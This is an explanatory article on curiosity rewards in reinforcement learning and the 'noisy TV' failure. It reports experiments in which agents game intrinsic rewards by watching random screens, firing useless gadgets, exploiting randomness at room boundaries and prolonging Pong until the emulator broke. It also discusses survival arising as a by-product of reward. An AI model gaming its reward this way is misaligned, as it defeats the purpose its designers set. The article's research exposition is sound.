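# Noisy-TV failures and the gaming of curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

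## How a curiosity reward works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high score. The score usually measures success at a task. A curiosity reward is a score that the program's own software computes from its experience, and it rises when the program meets something new, fails to predict what happens next, or learns something. Researchers add curiosity rewards to make programs explore, and the technique has helped programs make progress in mazes and video games where earlier methods failed. However, static on a television screen never becomes predictable, so a program rewarded for surprise can score highly by watching it without learning anything. Researchers call any such source of endless unpredictability a noisy TV, and the weakness is well known. It is a form of reward gaming, which means scoring highly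 on a reward as written without doing what its designers wanted.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The learner in reinforcement learning is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels pleasure. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in a given state. In a program that plays video games, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a probability for each button. To increase the reward, training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

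Training aims at the whole stream of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes this sum, the return, as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the closer γ comes to 1, the more far-sighted the agent. Small differences matter a good deal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds about 0.37 to the return; with γ = 0.9 it adds less than 0.00003.

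### Why task rewards were not enough

This works well when reward comes often, as with the running score of an arcade game, but in many tasks reward is rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a navigation task in the shooting game Doom in which the agent gets +1 for finding a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms, and zero for everything else. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. Until the agent first stumbles on the vest, it has no reward to learn from.

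Random button-pressing rarely gets an agent that far. In Pathak and colleagues' setup of Super Mario Bros., a long jump over a tall pipe can require choosing the same one of 14 actions twelve times in a row. An agent choosing uniformly at random would do this about once in 57 trillion attempts. The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero on it, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016).

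A designer can try to fill the gaps by hand, with small rewards for each step in the right direction. This is notoriously difficult and has to be repeated for every new environment, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out in its opening. The alternative is an intrinsic reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines this as a reward that the software computes only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment. Reward for the task is then called extrinsic. Pathak and colleagues added the two rewards at each step and trained the agent on the sum.

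### The loop

The most common curiosity reward needs a world model, a second network that predicts what the agent will observe next from what it sees and does.

1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. The policy selects an action, a, and the world model computes a prediction of the next state, f(s, a).
3. The agent carries out the action, and the environment moves to its actual next state, s′.
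4. The software measures the distance between f(s, a) and s′. This is the prediction error.
5. The agent receives the prediction error as its reward.
6. Training adjusts the world model to predict this transition better, and adjusts the policy towards actions that earned reward. Then the loop starts again.

As a formula, the reward is

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

that is, subtract the prediction from the observation number by number, square the differences and add them up. The two training processes work in opposite directions. Policy training seeks out prediction error; world-model training removes it. Exploration comes from the chase between them.

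Suppose an agent is in a dark room and observes only brightness, 0 for dark and 1 for light. The first time it flips the switch, the world model predicts 0.2 and the light comes on, so the reward is the squared prediction error, 0.8² = 0.64. After some training, the model predicts 0.7 and the reward for the same flip falls to 0.09. When the prediction reaches 0.95, the reward is only 0.0025, and the policy will shift towards other things in the building that still give a larger reward.

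If the room also contains a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction under squared error is 0.5. That prediction is off by 0.5 on every flip, so each flip gives a reward of 0.25, which further training can't reduce. This is a hundred times the reward the switch now gives.

### Surprisal, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Squared error is a special case. A world model can also put out a probability for each possible next state, and the reward can then be surprisal:

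r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

An outcome the model gave probability 1 has zero surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Burda and colleagues define their reward as surprisal and derive the squared-error formula from it. If the model's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on f(s, a), then −log p equals ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² / 2σ² plus a constant, so maximizing surprisal is equivalent to maximizing the squared error.

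The average surprisal of a random outcome, for someone who knows the true probabilities, is its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how much surprise a source keeps producing after an observer has learned everything it can about the source. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because most flips go as expected.

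Uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, if more data would remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if it is due to chance and no data would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but looking in a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word, which means head.

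One object can involve both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) works through the example of an unfamiliar coin. Someone who has just picked it up does not know whether it is biased, and a thousand flips will answer that, but the next flip will be as random as before.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed. Two classes of data points may overlap too much to tell apart when the learner has one measurement of each point, but separate cleanly once it has a second. For an artificial agent, then, what counts as noise depends on its sensors and the capacity of its world model as well as on the world.

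### Paying for rarity, progress or information

The simplest alternative to prediction error is a bonus for rarely visited states. The software counts the visits to each state, N, and gives a bonus proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus on the fourth visit is half the first, and on the hundredth it is a tenth. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

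Raw counts are useless when observations are images, because the same image almost never recurs. Bellemare and colleagues trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, then calculated a "pseudo-count" from how much that probability rises after one more sighting. For example, a rise from 1/10 to 2/11 corresponds to one sighting in ten observations. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames.

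Learning progress is the world model's prediction error on an event before a training update minus its error after the update. Improving the light-switch prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 would earn the agent 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. Further flips of the fair coin would earn it nothing on average, because the model has stopped improving.

An agent can hold several hypotheses about how its environment works and assign each a probability. Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The software computes it by comparing the probabilities before and after an observation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. An exact calculation over all the ways a complicated environment might work is usually infeasible, so practical systems approximate it.

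Surprisal and information gain stand in an exact relation, which Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* For a predictor that weighs its evidence correctly,

expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible entropy

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.75, and the expected surprisal is 0.81 bits. Chance accounts for 0.5 bits of this, because a flip has 1 bit of randomness if the coin is fair and none if it is two-headed, and the two cases are averaged. The other 0.31 bits are information gain, the amount the flip is expected to reveal about which kind of coin it is.

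Then the coin comes up tails, so it must be fair, and there is nothing left to learn about it. Yet the expected surprisal of the next flip has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore expects more reward from each flip after learning everything about the coin than before.

### The two designs of 1991 and the revival of 2017

Jürgen Schmidhuber published both the reward for error and the reward for improvement in 1991. The first design appeared in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). The controller received a reward whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward for a familiar situation would fade, and the controller would get "bored" and move on. The same learning mechanism served both curiosity and ordinary goals, which *Formal Theory of Creativity,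 Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) counts among the design's advantages.

Schmidhuber soon saw a flaw in his first design, which he described in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). In an environment with randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and collect reward even though the world model cannot be expected to improve. His second design therefore rewards improvement in the world model. Another module estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate.

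Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, set the two ideas side by side, reducing the second to its simplest form:

- Error: r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖
- Improvement: r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f⁺(s, a) − s′‖

Here f⁺ is the world model after one training step on the transition it has just seen.

Schmidhuber tested the second design in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent found the places where the model could improve and stayed there. The world was very small, and because the reported comparison was with random search, the result doesn't show how much the second design improved on the first. In 1995 he and his colleagues described a third version, which rewarded information gain.

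His later overview illustrates the behaviour he wanted with an environment that contains red boxes, each holding a new and easily learnable geometric pattern, and blue boxes full of white noise. An agent rewarded for improving its model only has to learn the policy of opening the next unopened red box.

These methods spread slowly, and Bellemare and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a lack of theoretical foundations might be the reason. A year later, a paper by Pathak and colleagues brought curiosity back into the mainstream. It returned to the first design, which rewards prediction error. Pathak and colleagues noted that an agent that predicts pixels would forever keep getting rewarded for watching leaves move in a breeze, but they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They therefore kept the error reward and changed what the world model predicts, replacing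 raw pixels with learned features meant to capture only what the agent can affect or what can affect it. With no reward from the game, their agent got through a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Both lines of research are still active. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) gives a robot a curiosity reward computed from the errors of its vision and world models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies the sequence of surprise, learning progress and information gain to agents built on language models.

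### Curiosity as a final goal

In all these systems, engineers add curiosity as a means of getting the agent to explore, and they judge it by how well the agent explores. Schmidhuber and Elon Musk, among others, have made the much larger claim that a highly curious superintelligence would be safe for people. Curiosity would then be a final goal, which the AI pursues for its own sake.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, a system's high intelligence does not ensure that its goals are good, so a case for the safety of curious AI has to rest on curiosity itself. That case depends heavily on what agents do when they maximize a curiosity reward, and on whether their failures come from crude formulas and weak world models or from the goal.

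## Why random noise keeps paying a curious agent

In the dark room, the reward for flipping the light switch fades as the world model improves, but the reward for flipping the coin stays at 0.25 per flip. A better world model would not help, because the problem is in the reward formula. With a perfect world model, only the coin would still produce a reward.

### The error that remains after learning

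Write p for the true probabilities of the next state after some action, and q for the probabilities that the world model assigns. The average surprisal is then

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The sum −Σ p log p is the entropy of the transition. The sum Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the model, which measures how wrong the model is. Training pushes the divergence towards zero but does not change the entropy. When q equals p, the divergence is zero and the expected reward equals the entropy. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

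Early in training, the divergence can dominate, so the agent is rewarded for seeking out things the model has yet to learn, as the designers intended. Late in training, only the entropy is left, so an agent that ranks actions by reward will prefer those with the most random outcomes.

With squared error, the lowest expected error a model can reach is the variance of the outcome. As Bhaskara and Wang note, a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and the variance is the expected squared distance from that average. Unlike entropy, variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Recording a fair coin's heads as 10 instead of 1, with tails as 0, raises the variance from 0.25 to 25 but leaves the entropy at 1 bit. An agent rewarded for squared error is therefore drawn more to a wall-sized screen of static than to a small lamp that flickers just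 as unpredictably, because the static changes its observations more.

The floor on prediction error appears even without an agent. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. The second image was identical to the first if the first was a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 if the first was a 1. The network could not eliminate its prediction errors on the random pairs, so a reward computed from those errors stayed much larger for them than for the repeated zeros.

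### A corridor and a screen

Suppose a building contains a corridor that the world model can learn. Each visit halves the prediction error there, so successive visits pay 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The building also contains a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. Like the coin in the dark room, the screen pays 0.25 on every visit, for ever. If the agent makes one visit per time step, the two streams of reward are worth

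corridor: 1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + … = 1 / (1 − γ/2)

screen: 0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.25γ² + … = 0.25 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Corridor | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 250 |

The first visit to the corridor gives four times as much reward as the screen, so a short-sighted agent prefers the corridor. The two are equally valuable at a discount factor of about 0.86. Above that, the screen is worth more, by a growing margin. Designers choose high discount factors so that an agent will cross many rooms to reach a distant goal, but a high discount factor also makes an endless series of small rewards valuable.

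If the agent can move freely between the two, its best plan at γ = 0.99 is to visit the corridor twice and then watch the screen forever, for a return of about 26. It explores as long as the learnable surprises give more reward than the noise. In a building with an endless supply of new corridors, it could get a reward of 1 at every step and would never need the screen.

Adding a reward for the task may not draw the agent away from the screen either. A goal with a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth 0.37 at the start, while the screen is worth 25. Designers can shrink the curiosity reward, as Burda and colleagues did when they multiplied it by 0.01 and combined it with the score in a few Atari games. At that weight the screen is worth 0.25, less than the goal, but the corridor is worth only 0.02, so the incentive to explore has shrunk by the same factor.

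Bhaskara and Wang ran an experiment that closely resembles this example. Their world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The pictures in the left half never changed, while each cell in the right half showed a new random picture at every visit. The agent started on the random side. Within a few thousand steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had stopped visiting the learnable half.

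After 35,000 steps, the curious agent's world model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half of the world. A model that predicts grey for all 200 pixels has an error of √(200 × 0.25) = 7.07, so the agent had in effect learned nothing about that half. An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35. The setting is harsh, with noise in half the world and at the starting point, but all five runs gave the same result.

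### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen this failure in the video games they studied, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other task reward.

The first experiments used a maze without a television. Agents trained only on the reward for reaching the goal did not find it in any trial. When a curiosity reward was added, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

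The world model in these agents predicted features of the next image, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Burda and colleagues compared two kinds of features. Random features come from a network whose weights are set at random and never trained. Inverse dynamics features, which Pathak and colleagues had introduced, come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it.

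The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long enough runs.

Inverse dynamics features gave so little protection because the agent changed the channel itself. A network that learns these features by guessing the agent's actions should ignore whatever is unrelated to them. But a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just used the remote control, so training encourages the network to keep the picture among its features.

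Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the television stays surprising even after the agent has seen every show, because the choice of channel is still random. With ten equally likely channels, a world model that recognizes all ten shows still has only a one in ten chance of predicting the next one, so each press yields about 3.32 bits of surprisal on average.

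Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the agent sometimes left the television, but only when its surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on the screen. This fits the corridor calculation, in which the agent leaves the noise for anything that gives a larger reward. Another possible reason for the late successes is that the agent begins to learn from the task reward after reaching the goal a few times by chance. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

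The experiment shows that a source of noise can badly delay an agent that otherwise solves the task. It is weaker evidence of how strongly noise attracts agents in general, because Burda and colleagues used only one maze, with a television they had designed to be a trap, and measured progress towards the goal rather than time spent in front of the screen.

### Where lasting error comes from

A television is only one way to keep prediction error high. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes of prediction error:

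- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too limited to represent the pattern.
- Training fails to find the best version of the model.

Prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from too few examples. But the agent's software measures only the total error, so it can't determine from a single large error whether it came from too few examples or something else, such as random noise.

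Mavor-Parker and colleagues put the same difficulty as an equation from statistics:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the model's average answer across all the datasets it might have trained on. Variance is how much the model's answer would change from one dataset to another, and it shrinks as data accumulates. A curious agent should seek high variance, but its reward is the sum of all three terms.

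**Noise already in view.** Pathak and colleagues tested this case in the Doom maze. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise, in a fixed region, whatever the agent did. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels had solved the same task without the noise, and now it struggled. (Pathak and colleagues' own agent, with inverse dynamics features, still got a perfect score.)

Unlike the television, this noise was present everywhere the agent went. If every step earns the same extra reward c on average, every endless course of action gains the same c / (1 − γ), so the noise gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. But its random fluctuations can still make it hard to detect the small differences in reward that carry useful information. The episode also ended when the agent found the vest, so finding it ended the extra reward from the noise. Pathak and colleagues did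 not separate these effects.

Noise in one fixed place, such as a flickering wall, gives the agent a reason to stay near it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built a wall of random pixels into the middle room of a three-room maze. In another version, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it did nothing. The established curiosity methods they tested explored less with either kind of noise, and the photographs generally reduced exploration more.

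A remote control that switches on noise is worse than a noisy wall because the agent doesn't have to travel to it. The reward is one action away at every step, so an untrained agent that tries actions at random will find it almost at once. Policy training then makes the agent take that action more often.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. An agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse dynamics features visited 91% of them. Hou and colleagues then added a control that, when switched on, froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its real position and speed. Coverage fell to 13%. The test itself causes part of the fall, since a frozen car can't explore, but the other methods faced the same handicap and some still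 covered more than half the bins.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds of four and six rooms. One action had no effect except to scramble about half of the next observation. Agents rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer places when this action produced noise than when it did nothing.

A process can follow strict rules and still look random to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, a single image of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is moving left or right, so a model that receives one image at a time may get the direction wrong about half the time, however long it trains. Two consecutive images would show the direction.

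Engineers routinely handle simple cases of missing information by adding a short memory. Burda and colleagues gave their agents the last four game frames instead of one. *Learning to See through Action*, which trains simulated robot arms, adds a memory to the world model because one camera frame can't show the momentum of the arm's joints. But a short memory can't reveal an opponent's cards or what is behind a closed door, so an agent that can keep drawing cards or opening doors can keep earning curiosity rewards, just as it would from a noisy TV.

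A curious agent can also keep earning reward from something that isn't random if its world model is too weak to predict it. For example, if a screen shows the digits of π one after another, a model that can't compute π will find them as unpredictable as the random channels, and the agent will earn reward for every digit indefinitely. With a model able to compute π, the agent would receive no reward because each digit would be predicted perfectly.

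A similar failure occurred in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes where the agent carries a laser-like gadget. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find a goal in mazes where the gadget was useless. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward still learned to keep firing it. Each shot left a mark on the wall, and the world model could not predict what the mark would look like. According to Savinov and Lillicrap, predicting the marks should be possible in theory but apparently requires more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has.

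The gadget was a noisy TV for that agent but would not be one for an agent with a good enough model of the laser. Prediction error alone does not distinguish the two situations. Bhaskara and Wang similarly note that the prediction error that remains after long training should in theory equal the environment's randomness, but in practice also includes error from regularities that the particular network and training method will never pick up.

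An agent with a more capable world model will stop getting reward from laser marks, and perhaps from digits of π. But it will still get reward from flips of a fair coin if it has no way to foresee the result, however capable its model becomes.

### Noise that nobody built as a trap

Nearly all the experiments so far put noise where an agent was sure to meet it. It is harder to say how often agents run into such traps elsewhere, but researchers have found some by accident.

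A noisy-TV failure appeared in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop Atari agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of button presses, many researchers test them with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. While testing their random-network method, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on ordinary prediction error, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

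At the boundary, one randomly repeated step decides whether the agent stays in the room or enters the next, and the world model can't predict which will happen. If the two possible screens have features a distance D apart and probabilities p and 1 − p, the expected squared error of any prediction is at least p(1 − p)D². In the middle of a room, an extra step moves a small figure by a few pixels, so D is small. At the boundary, it replaces the entire picture, so the agent had found the place where a little randomness in its controls produced the largest possible prediction error.

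This agent's final average score was 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward reached 2,497. Similar behaviour appeared in two other Atari games, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Researchers had added the noise to the games for another purpose, and it was far less conspicuous than a television.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a trap in the original rules of another Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen and re-enters, the banks reappear in random places. In gameplay videos of an earlier curiosity agent, the researchers noticed the car continually leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. The agent could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

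This agent scored well because some of the new banks appeared directly on top of the car, which earned points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained such an agent and found that the share of the maze the car covered dropped sharply as the score rose. Burda and colleagues had reported not seeing the noisy-TV effect in games, but they judged their agents mainly by game score, which in Bank Heist can be high even when an agent is caught in a trap.

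Noise has many potential sources outside games. Pathak and colleagues mention leaves in a breeze, moving shadows, the behaviour of other agents and imprecise motors, and Quartz gives the example of light shimmering off a waterfall. Not all of these would necessarily trap an agent. Background noise that is much the same everywhere mostly makes differences in reward harder to detect. Noise can trap an agent only if the agent can stay close to it or set it off, and if it yields more reward than anything else available.

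Prediction error was a useful signal in a simulated robotics experiment where the scene had little randomness. In *Learning to See through Action*, robot arms moved in front of a fixed camera while a vision model learned to compress and reconstruct the images. The baseline reward favored images that the vision model reconstructed badly. Adding the world model's raw prediction error to this reward reduced the vision model's final error by 6.8%.

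It also made the arm tend towards big, jerky motions, even when these were not the most informative ones, because large movements change the image a lot and so make prediction errors larger. The world model was reliably worse at predicting violent motion, so this happened without a television. The evidence for the jerkiness is a comparison of example recordings. The simulation had no wind, passers-by or changing daylight, all of which a physical robot would meet, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the robot's curiosity reward they would supply.

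## What purely curious agents did in games and simulators

Burda and colleagues ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments. Two were the maze with and without its television, and the others were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with two learning players, and two robotics tasks. Outside the maze, the agents' only reward was the error in predicting features of the next observation. They never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended.

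### Playing without a score

Burda and colleagues recorded the game scores but didn't use them in training, so any high scores were a by-product of curiosity. Agents using inverse dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score.

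In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and each brick earns points. Each hit also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which the world model predicts less well, so hitting bricks raised the curiosity reward along with the score.

In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent got through much of the first level. Burda and colleagues' agents, with about 100 times as much training, passed several levels. When they increased the number of copies of the game running in parallel from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They compared the two set-ups after equal numbers of training updates, so the larger one also had about 16 times as much play to learn from.

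The robotics tasks gave similar results. A simulated robot with eight joints developed something like a walk, and an agent controlling a paddle learned to intercept and hit two balls.

However, Burda and colleagues found that curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In a few games, the score fell during training as if the agent were trying to minimize it. They suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring or that the agent may explore badly, but they do not work out which reason applies to which game. In ordinary one-player Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points.

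Burda and colleagues also trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge using only a random network distillation reward, which measures how unfamiliar an observation is. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level. In four of five runs, the agent's best game scored 6,700 points, compared with an average of 4,753 for human players. The agents did not score this high consistently, because once an action such as picking up an object had become familiar, they had no reason to repeat it.

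### Why the agents avoided dying

Reinforcement learning systems usually stop adding up reward when a game ends. If every step brings some positive reward, dying means losing all later reward, so the agent will learn to survive regardless of what the reward is for. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. They didn't want their agents to have this incentive, so they kept adding up future rewards past death and into the next game.

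The agents still avoided dying. Death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it brought little curiosity reward.

Suppose an agent has reached a part of the game where it gets a reward of 0.5 per step, and that getting there from the start takes 100 steps with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the agent dies, it has to make the trip again, so its future reward is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 50, or about 18, which is a loss of about 32. If the trip took only 10 steps, the agent would lose about 5.

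Self-preservation was therefore a by-product of the reward, which had no term for survival. The agents avoided death only because it sent them back to the start, far from the unpredictable parts of these games.

By the same calculation, dying can be the better choice. If the agent's surroundings give a reward of only 0.1 per step, staying is worth 10. Dying returns the agent to the start, and if the only way to the richer area leads through there, dying is worth 18. Burda and colleagues describe death in their set-up as a transition "to be avoided only if it is boring".

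Experiments with simulated humanoid robots had mixed results. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues rewarded a humanoid only for prediction error. The simulation stopped whenever the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, which cut off the reward. The robot spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) placed a humanoid near a cliff, on a treadmill, or on a pedestal where the simulator threw objects at it. Agents rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls". These results probably differ from those of Groth and colleagues because a fall offered these agents many new body positions, whereas Groth and colleagues' simulation stopped before the robot could fall.

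Agents can also be drawn to danger without dying. Burda and colleagues saw this in agents trained on random network distillation together with the game score. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

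They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones, which keeps the novelty reward high. Their record of one episode fits this. Eight of the reward peaks they labelled came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four came when it lost a life.

### The Pong game that outlasted its emulator

In two-player Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles. They shared the first layers of one neural network, but each chose its own moves. Because the same system played both sides, the score couldn't show how skilled the agents were, so Burda and colleagues measured how long the games lasted.

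The rallies grew longer until they exceeded a step limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The emulator then began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions. The sudden change in the picture crashed the policy, and the graph of game length shows an abrupt jump at that point.

The paper does not show that the agents were trying to break their simulator to get an endless supply of surprise, though it looks that way. They were already learning to prolong rallies, and a long enough rally leads to the breakdown, so their behaviour would look the same whether or not the breakdown attracted them. The random colours may have produced a high prediction error, as a noisy TV does, but the paper does not report the curiosity reward after the failure. It would be better evidence if agents that had met the fault then reached the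 rally length that triggers it sooner than agents playing on an emulator without the fault.

### Scattered blocks and animated flowers

In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) let a simulated robot arm play with six blocks. Its curiosity reward was the disagreement among several world models, which estimates reducible uncertainty. They note that agents with such rewards tend to throw, flip and poke objects, because small differences in how a block is hit lead to large differences in where it ends up. The motion can be hard to predict without being random, as with the laser marks in DeepMind Lab.

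This affected what the robot could do later. After the play period, Sancaktar and colleagues gave it tasks that it had to solve by planning with the world models it had learned. They compared the curiosity reward alone with a combination of curiosity and a reward for orderly arrangements:

| Task | Curiosity alone | Curiosity plus order |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of 3 blocks | 40% | 75% |
| Pyramid of 5 blocks | 14% | 49% |
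| Pyramid of 6 blocks | 2% | 18% |
| Picking up and placing blocks | 90% | 90% |
| Throwing blocks | 49% | 32% |

The curious robot learned more about throwing than about building. With a reward for order alone, the robot could instead line up some blocks and then leave them untouched for the rest of the episode, because moving them would spoil the line.

A robot driven by curiosity can learn to handle objects with control. Groth and colleagues also gave a simulated arm two cubes in a bin and rewarded it only for prediction error. It learned to push the cubes and then to lift them. At around 40,000 episodes it had begun carrying cubes out of the workspace, which Groth and colleagues describe as deliberate, and after about 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners. The evidence comes from descriptions of example runs, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour would recur.

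In physical tests for *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), a Baxter robot grasped more objects under a curious policy than under a random one. It also spent more time near the edges of its bin, where the walls block objects and make their motion more complicated. Here the attraction to unpredictable motion was useful, because data about contact with objects is valuable for training prediction models.

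*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes the developer Peter Whidden's account of a hobby-scale project in the game Pokémon Red, where progress can take tens of thousands of actions. His software stored a shrunken copy of each new screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen did not closely match any stored copy. The agent quickly left its starting room, then got stuck in one part of the first town.

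That area had animated water, animated flowers and characters walking about, which kept combining into screens the agent had not seen before. The agent could earn reward more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town. When Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. His reward involved no prediction, so the noisy-TV failure is not confined to rewards for prediction error.

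### Losing track of unexplored places

A curiosity reward can also fail by running out in the wrong place. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes:

1. The agent happens to enter the west maze and explores half of it, using up the novelty reward along the way.
2. A random action takes it into the east maze, which is full of new places, and it explores all of that.
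3. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers reward, but the path to it no longer does.
4. Training on the east maze has overwritten what the network had learned about the west, so the agent no longer knows the way.

The agent is left among familiar places with nothing to guide it to unfamiliar ones. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), letting the reward grow back over time would not solve this because the same sequence could repeat endlessly.

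The two mazes are hypothetical, and Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment as a hypothesis about why curious agents struggle. Their algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, against about 11,500 for the best curiosity methods of the time. But the algorithm explored a version of the game without randomness and could reset the game to a saved state, so the gap in scores doesn't show how much of the curiosity methods' trouble came from detachment.

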